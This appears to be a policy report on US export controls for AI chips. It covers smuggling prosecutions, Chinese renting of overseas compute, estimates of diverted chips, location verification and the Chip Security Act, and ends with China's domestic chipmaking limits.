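The largest American prosecution involves most of these steps. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* summarises the allegations that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the brokers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to get through a Commerce Department inspection, and that surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

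One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro is not a defendant. It ended its dealings with all three and says the indictment did not affect its business, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

Some smugglers ship directly from the United States. In an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors allege that straw buyers said the chips were for American customers or for countries where exports needed no licence. They also allege that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Details of this and other cases come from Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, Tom's Hardware's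 *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* and Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*.

| Case | Goods | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates, charged March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to the Southeast Asian company | Sun pleaded guilty; co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw's case is pending; Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive |
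| Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer, arrested by October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers, through Malaysia and Singapore | Case pending |
| Haochun Hsu and Hao Global, Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, Operation Gatekeeper | Relabelled Nvidia chips | Police arrested both in late 2025 |
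| Janford Realtor, charged November 2025 | Hundreds of Nvidia chips, including at least 50 H200s | Prosecutors charged four people |

The dollar values can overstate how much reached China. In the Hao Global case, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having arrived, based on the plea deal. Punishments can be much lighter than the 20-year maximum. In June 2026, a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Outside the United States, Singapore charged three people in 2025 over transactions worth $390 million, and Taiwan indicted nine in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300.

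### How renting works

To rent computing, a Chinese company signs a contract with an operator whose data centre is in, say, Malaysia. The operator imports the chips legally and installs them. The company connects over the internet, uploads its code and training data, and downloads the finished model's weights. The chips never enter China, so no customs officer can stop them, but the company gets the same weights it would have got by using its own chips.

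The customer can also help pay for the chips. Apex Enterprise Solutions is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and other firms for computing in Southeast Asia, according to a person familiar with the arrangement who spoke to Reuters. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry. Corporate records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed pledged computer equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. A Chinese company could therefore finance a data centre and hold a claim on its equipment without importing a chip.

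Renting lets a large company use the newest chips in one connected cluster, with technical support, whereas Nvidia refuses to support or repair restricted products that reach China illegally. The drawback is that the operator can cut the customer off, and the US government can tell it to do so. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) blames the Commerce Department's delay in replacing the AI Diffusion Rule for the flow of billions of dollars' worth of chips to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

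### Estimates on one scale

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading. Researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. The measure leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it is only a rough guide to what a cluster can do.

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its researchers repeatedly simulated two kinds of smuggling operation, one using small shell companies and the other using cloud companies that secretly passed on some of the chips they bought. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers those claims unreliable.

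Epoch AI's newer estimate covers chips smuggled through the end of 2025 and combines two methods. For the first, Epoch looked at exports and added up nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists had described as diverted or missing. It then lowered the figure to allow for false reports and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

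Most of that range comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China. If investigators had discovered 80% of all smuggling, the total would be under 190,000, but if they had discovered 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess is that they discovered about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Super Micro case and Megaspeed account for roughly 90% of the alleged total. No court has yet heard a charge that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that it diverted none.

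A later check, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compares customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have to lie to the exporting country but have less reason to lie to China, where the chips are welcome. But countries also classify goods differently, and ordinary servers may account for part of the gap. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

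None of these figures includes renting. The Institute for Progress, another Washington research group, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh reports those shares from Nikkei Asia in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*, but doesn't explain how the institute reached them. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. If it still had only those, a quarter of its total compute would be about 620,000 rented H100-equivalents, and a third would be about 930,000. China will own more chips by then, so the institute's shares probably imply larger numbers.

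| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents (90% range) | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, smuggling | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), as converted by Epoch AI | Renting; smuggling in 2025 |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Renting |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Renting |
| Epoch AI, customs gap | 2024 and 2025 | About 180,000, at Super Micro prices | Renting; routes other than Malaysia |
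| Institute for Progress, renting | End of 2026 | 620,000 or more | Smuggling |
| Institute for Progress, renting | End of 2027 | 930,000 or more | Smuggling |

The agreement among the three smuggling estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them draw on the third. ChinaTalk's analyst based his estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about dealers. The customs records are more independent. They support the view that the trade is worth billions of dollars, but they don't show whether Epoch AI's median is right.

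An upper limit on renting is easier to estimate than the actual amount. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for rent. The 620,000 would be about 7% of those, so Chinese customers could rent that many without other customers noticing a shortage.

These numbers count against Amodei's argument of January 2025 that smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. At Super Micro prices, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth nearly $12 billion, and those at the bottom of its range about $5 billion. But 660,000 H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. China would surely have bought far more if it could have ordered chips freely.

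### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, according to Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Its first head was Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In the year after June 2024, Megaspeed bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

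US officials visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres in September 2024 and saw chips still in their boxes. They suspected the chips might be on their way to China but had no firm evidence, according to the New York Times investigation summarised in 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. Epoch AI cites a later Bloomberg report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or in a building that Nvidia didn't count.

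Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls, and it hired an American law firm to check, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Some US officials suspect Alice Huang, who left the company in August 2025, of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

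The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

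Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months" but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a repost on a partisan website. Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The freeze began the month China restricted rare earth exports, so Commerce may have been reluctant to upset the trade truce that followed. It may also have seen little to gain from listing a company Nvidia had already dropped, or wanted to leave the matter to criminal investigators.

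House Democrats suspect that Nvidia influenced the investigation. They asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick for records by 1 December, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

The lack of proof is a poor excuse for the delay, because Commerce does not need proof of a crime to list a company. It based the November listings on a "significant risk" that Megaspeed, five affiliates and Alibaba's Apex were diverting chips or might do so. That low standard lets BIS act before the chips disappear, but it can also lead to the listing of innocent companies. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and intends to contest it, and Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* found it unclear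 what evidence the government had against Apex. If Apex only rented computing, it did what Washington had allowed Chinese companies to do for years.

### Getting the most from BIS's budget

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS, and spent about $55 million a year on enforcement. That money has to cover all controlled goods, including those that might reach Russia. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth thirteen times the bureau's whole budget. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the bureau for fiscal 2026.

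No public study seems to compare what licensing, customer checks and penalties achieve per dollar, but the cases give some indication. Licensing makes buyers explain themselves to the government before the chips leave, and gives BIS a record of large shipments. But BIS must pay officials to read applications from many honest buyers, and a dishonest buyer can give it the same false story it gave the manufacturer.

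Customer checks cost BIS less because sellers carry them out, and only a few companies sell AI servers in quantity. The checks can also work. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case could not have stored or used most of the servers it ordered. A seller might have discovered this by asking about the buyer's floor space and electricity supply. But sellers profit from not asking, and in that case prosecutors accuse people inside the business of helping.

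Fines give sellers a reason to question their customers. Suppose a broker buys $100 million of servers and resells them for $150 million. If investigators catch one scheme in four, smuggling loses money on average only when the fine exceeds $200 million, four times the profit. CNAS calculates that several cases reported in 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. Established server makers can pay such a fine, unlike shell companies.

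Customer checks backed by large fines on sellers are therefore probably the best use of BIS's money. Rewards for whistleblowers would make these checks more effective at little cost, since employees often know about a scheme long before an inspector does. CNAS points to a similar programme for financial crime that has helped the US government collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

### What the November rule can reach

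The November 2026 rule works best against large data centres that openly serve Chinese companies. Their operators have contracts, tenants and power connections that are hard to hide, and need a steady supply of new American chips. The rule also makes smuggling through Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries harder, because most buyers there now have to apply to BIS before receiving any chips.

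It does much less about chips already in China, or about smugglers who ship from American warehouses with false papers, as the Operation Gatekeeper defendants allegedly did. Smugglers can also move to countries outside the list of five, although BIS can add countries to it and has threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A Chinese company can still rent computing inside the United States, or rent small amounts from unconnected operators abroad. President Trump went much further on 20 November, when he said the government was not allowing data centres "to go into other countries", but he gave no details and had not briefed his officials.

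Closing off legal renting could also push some customers towards smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while renting was still allowed. The National Law Review (2026) asks why anyone would have diverted chips when renting them seemed to be lawful. Some buyers may have wanted hardware that no foreign operator could switch off. Customers who were content to rent now have a reason to buy smuggled chips too, though these are harder to assemble into one large cluster.

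### Records that would measure the leak

BIS could use a random audit to estimate smuggling without having to guess how many smugglers get caught. It would pick a thousand serial numbers at random from the chips sold to a region and send inspectors to find those chips. If a hundred were missing without explanation, about a tenth of the region's chips would probably have leaked. CNAS recommends requiring companies to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, and these notices would provide the list of serial numbers. BIS can use customs data to decide which routes to examine first. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a tool that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go.

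Electricity records would help to expose dummy servers, because they use no power. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A data centre that imported thousands of chips but used little electricity would be worth inspecting, even though the chips might just be idle.

Measuring rented compute would require operators to report how many chip-hours they sold and the ultimate parent of each customer, including customers who came through a reseller. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without this kind of customer information, the US government cannot know how China uses compute. The November rule makes sellers collect some of it, but they only have to be able to show BIS their evidence about a data centre's customers. Unless BIS gathers those records and adds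 them up, it won't know how much computing Chinese companies rent.

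## Chips that can prove where they are and what they run

The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly faked the boxes and labels that an inspector sees when visiting a warehouse. Location verification instead checks the chip itself. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia already offers software that does a basic version of this, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Researchers have also proposed chips that would run only under a current licence, or would record what they had trained, but these would need new hardware.

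### How a delay limits distance

The manufacturer stores a secret key, a long number unique to the chip, in the chip's hardware. To check the chip, a trusted server sends it a random number, called a challenge. The chip uses the key to turn the challenge into a signature, which it sends back. The server uses a matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip, without learning the secret key. Each challenge is new, so nobody can reuse a recorded reply.

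The server also times the exchange. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in the same city. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. If someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its reply cannot arrive in under about 38 milliseconds. (Radio signals through air are about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious server would allow for them.)

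A slow reply rules out almost none of the distant places that a quick one would. A chip in Singapore might take 40 milliseconds to answer because the network is busy or the message took a roundabout route. Every millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Even so, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. It is harder to confirm which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to confirm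 that a chip was still in Vietnam.

Satellite positioning (GPS) is much more precise than timed messages, but it is easier to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. A forger can broadcast false satellite signals. A forger can also delay timed messages to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without the chip's key.

Key theft is therefore the most serious weakness. Someone who copied the key could use it in another computer near the server, which would answer on time while the real chip ran in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

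Cruder tampering helps a smuggler less because it tends to look suspicious, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. A damaged key produces an invalid signature, and a disconnected chip doesn't reply. But chips also break down without tampering, and some owners keep theirs offline for security, so an investigator still has to find out why a chip isn't replying.

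### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor the health of their GPUs. The customer installs a small program that reports temperatures, power use and errors to Nvidia. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the service estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as looking up its internet address would.

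The program can also collect measurements that the GPU has signed with its own key, which show that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, the basic software built into it. Nvidia supports these signed checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor the H100 and H200, older Hopper-generation chips that feature in several smuggling cases, but does not offer the signed check for them.

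On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia delivered about that many in ten days of mid-2025 in its 72-chip racks alone. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

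Megaspeed was a company of this kind. Fleet Intelligence might have exposed the reported shortfall in its GPUs sooner, but only if Nvidia had compared the chips that reported in with the chips it had sold, and had stopped selling to Megaspeed until it accounted for the missing ones. A company that diverts chips has no reason to install the software on them.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in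 writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which suggests that it can do at least basic tracking.

CSET has published the fullest comparison of methods for tracking chips, which Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three researchers, discusses in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The researchers considered inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and geolocation, and asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals passed. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up,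 and says timed signals have "serious limitations".

A simulation cannot show how well the method resists a determined smuggler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentioned a demonstration on an H100 in 2025, but nobody seems to have published the results of a large trial in which people tried to cheat.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed to include the bill in the final annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still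 had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

The act would not necessarily require timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. Sworn statements from companies would also qualify, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little since, and she describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET rejected inventory software as not secure enough, so Commerce could comply with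 the act by choosing a method that smugglers can defeat.

The committee's text calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The legal requirement therefore depends on what is technically feasible. If chipmakers persuade Commerce that timed signals are not ready, they may be able to comply with paperwork alone.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. This matters because a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips for the day or fill the racks with dummies.

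The act would let officials find out where chips are, but not switch off a stolen one. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects.

### Licences, cluster limits and training records

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for hardware. Methods in the last group could check how people use chips as well as where the chips are. Three designs would do this in different ways.

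#### Licences that expire

An offline licence is a short file, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that allows a chip to do a set amount of work. A protected counter inside the chip tracks how much it has done. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence. A licence for 7.7 × 10²¹ operations would last 90 days on an H100 running at its full 16-bit speed.

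The chip needs no internet connection and doesn't report its location. If the owner can't account for the chip, the regulator refuses the next licence. Smuggled chips would then lose most of their value within a few months, so dealers could no longer charge double for them.

#### Limits on linking chips

Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging the adjustments they calculate for its weights. A cluster limit would let each chip exchange data quickly with a small approved group and only slowly with any other chip. If a model has 100 billion weights and each adjustment takes 2 bytes, the chips must share about 200 gigabytes in every round of training. This takes 4 seconds on a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second and 200 seconds on one that carries 1 gigabyte per second. Over 100,000 rounds, the exchanges alone would take about 5 days on the fast link and more than 7 months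 on the slow one.

If chips could exchange only limited data outside a small group, that group could still run a finished model. An exporter could then sell chips that can answer users' questions but are poor at training large models. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train with fewer exchanges between groups.

#### Records of training

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips record what they train. Each chip would periodically calculate a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, a short number that changes if any weight changes but doesn't reveal the weights. The developer would keep its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector could later choose some chips and check that their fingerprints match the saved copies. The developer would also rerun a few short stretches of training, chosen by the inspector,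 on an isolated computer that both sides had examined. That computer would report only whether each result matched the next saved copy, so the inspector would not see the code or data.

The inspector can check a random sample of the chips rather than all of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips worked on a secret model, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips would include none of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips worked on it, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

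The records must also account for nearly all of the data centre's work. In 30 days at half speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations. The limit in the MIRI draft treaty, 10²⁴, is 8% of that, so a developer could hide a banned run in a fairly small gap in the records. Reruns are also imperfect because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, and allowing for these differences leaves a little room for cheating.

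Parts of all three designs already exist:

| Design | Works today | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Nvidia's chips can check signatures on their firmware | A counter the owner cannot reset, and circuits that enforce the limit |
| Cluster limits | Makers can fix link speeds in the factory, as Nvidia did for the A800 | Chips that recognise approved partners and control every route for data |
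| Training records | Signed checks of a chip's identity and firmware; logs that the developer keeps | Protected circuits that record what the chip trained |

A firmware update might add weaker versions of these controls to existing chips. But a government that relies on the controls against a rival state must expect that state to take the chips apart, and current data-centre chips aren't designed to resist such tampering.

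### Security and foreign trust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give hackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the 2025 version ruled out any requirement for "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and that a location check doesn't need one. This reply is mostly convincing for checks that use timed signals, because the chip only has to sign a number. Nvidia has also published the code of its monitoring program, which can read data but not change settings. The stored keys and the list of chip locations would still need protection.

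The security objection is much stronger against expiring licences. Someone who stole the signing key could license any number of smuggled chips, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down data centres in many countries. Slowing chips when their licences expire, instead of stopping them, would limit the damage but also punish smugglers less.

Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that Washington could track or control. At the end of July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to license the H20, Beijing summoned Nvidia to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Chinese officials suspected a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to reach or control it. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".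 China has shown no public evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and it had a commercial motive to steer buyers towards Huawei. But its worry about future chips had some basis, since a senior American official said within days that Washington was discussing software or physical changes to track them.

Friendly buyers could accept checks on their chips in return for easier access. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues for such conditions in place of blanket bans. If the checks were reliable, Washington could license a Malaysian data centre on condition that its chips keep responding to them. Richard Rudometkin, whose American company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules slowed honest customers down, but that he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

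### Cost and the chips already sold

The signals are cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, a small fraction of BIS's annual enforcement spending. Investigating suspicious results would probably cost far more. If BIS checked a million chips and 0.1% of the compliant ones gave a false alarm, it would have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

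Owners can install such software on many chips they already have, but smugglers' customers won't. If BIS had a register of which chips Nvidia had sold to whom, it could ask the first buyer about every chip that never responded. This wouldn't recover the chips already in China, but it would help count them and identify who diverted them.

Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. BIS would still need customer records to enforce its remote-access rule.

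### A trial that would settle feasibility

An independent laboratory could test location checks by putting several thousand chips of different generations in ordinary data centres, including some near borders. It would then pay a skilled team to secretly move some of the chips and make them appear not to have moved. The team should have physical access to the chips and several months to work. The people running the checks would not know which chips had moved, and the laboratory would publish how many they found, how long it took and how many false alarms they raised.

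If the checks caught all of 300 moved chips, statisticians could normally be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would escape detection. But that calculation assumes that escapes are independent, and a method that defeats the checks on one chip may work on every chip of the same model. The skill of the attackers therefore matters more than the number of chips. If they failed after a serious attempt, the industry could no longer call the technology untested. The checks might still be worth having if attackers could defeat them only by taking each chip apart, because smugglers would have to repeat that work on thousands of chips.

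Training records need a different trial, in which a developer would run several declared training jobs and one undeclared job. Inspectors would have to find the undeclared job without seeing the developer's code or data. They would also have to recognize that a second developer had hidden nothing.

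## China's ability to make its own AI chips

Location checks and licences have no effect on chips that China makes for itself. Export controls could hold China back in this decade but leave the United States with a tougher competitor in the next, so supporters and opponents of the controls could both be right about those chips.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the machine can print lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines use immersion, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image, but they still can't print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure.

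SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no access to EUV machines. Its newest process, N+3, still makes wires as close as 32.5 nanometres apart, according to a microscope study summarised in Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. SMIC achieves this with multiple patterning, in which it divides one layer's pattern among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. With four masks, the lines on each can be 130 nanometres apart, which DUV prints easily, and the four sets fit between one another on the wafer.

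According to Cnews.cz, SMIC probably uses at least four exposures for its finest layers, so the lithography machine spends at least four times as long on each layer as a single exposure would take. Each extra exposure also requires more coating, etching and cleaning, and each pattern has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If each additional step ruined 0.1% of the chips, a hundred such steps would ruin nearly 10%.

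SMIC's results are impressive but still well behind TSMC's. Its N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 showed it was denser than before but much less efficient than foreign rivals' chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic and expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser, but it expects TSMC's to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the decade.

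China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that chipmakers used in volume. A team that already knows the design works can go faster, but it still has to make mirrors and light sources that only a few Western suppliers have mastered. Epoch AI thinks Chinese advanced lithography machines are unlikely to matter until after 2030.

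### How many chips a wafer yields

Each wafer holds many dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips. One defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, then:

Share of dies that work = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor whose die measures 137 mm². If 70% of these dies work, the wafer has about 0.0026 defects per mm². The table applies that rate to larger dies on a standard 300 mm wafer, allowing for the incomplete dies at the edge.

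| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies on a wafer | Share that work | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | about 460 | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | about 143 | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | about 80 | 18% | about 14 |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | about 64 | 12% | about 8 |

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, and each of the two chips in the table needs two dies. At this defect rate, a wafer would give about 25 Ascend 950s but only 7 of the older 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

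SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made with DUV at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the die size. If 40% of Ascend 950 dies work, a wafer produces 28 working chips, but if the 40% refers to phone processors, the same rate of defects would leave only about 5 working Ascend 950s per wafer.

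The number of wafers is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calls these estimates conservative, and Huawei is also building its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. That would take about 3,600 wafers a month at 25 chips per wafer, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity that year, and about 18,000 a month at 5 chips per wafer, or 30%. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other AI chip designers, but in either case it could probably make more Ascend dies than Huawei can use, because Huawei lacks the memory to go with them.

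### The memory shortage

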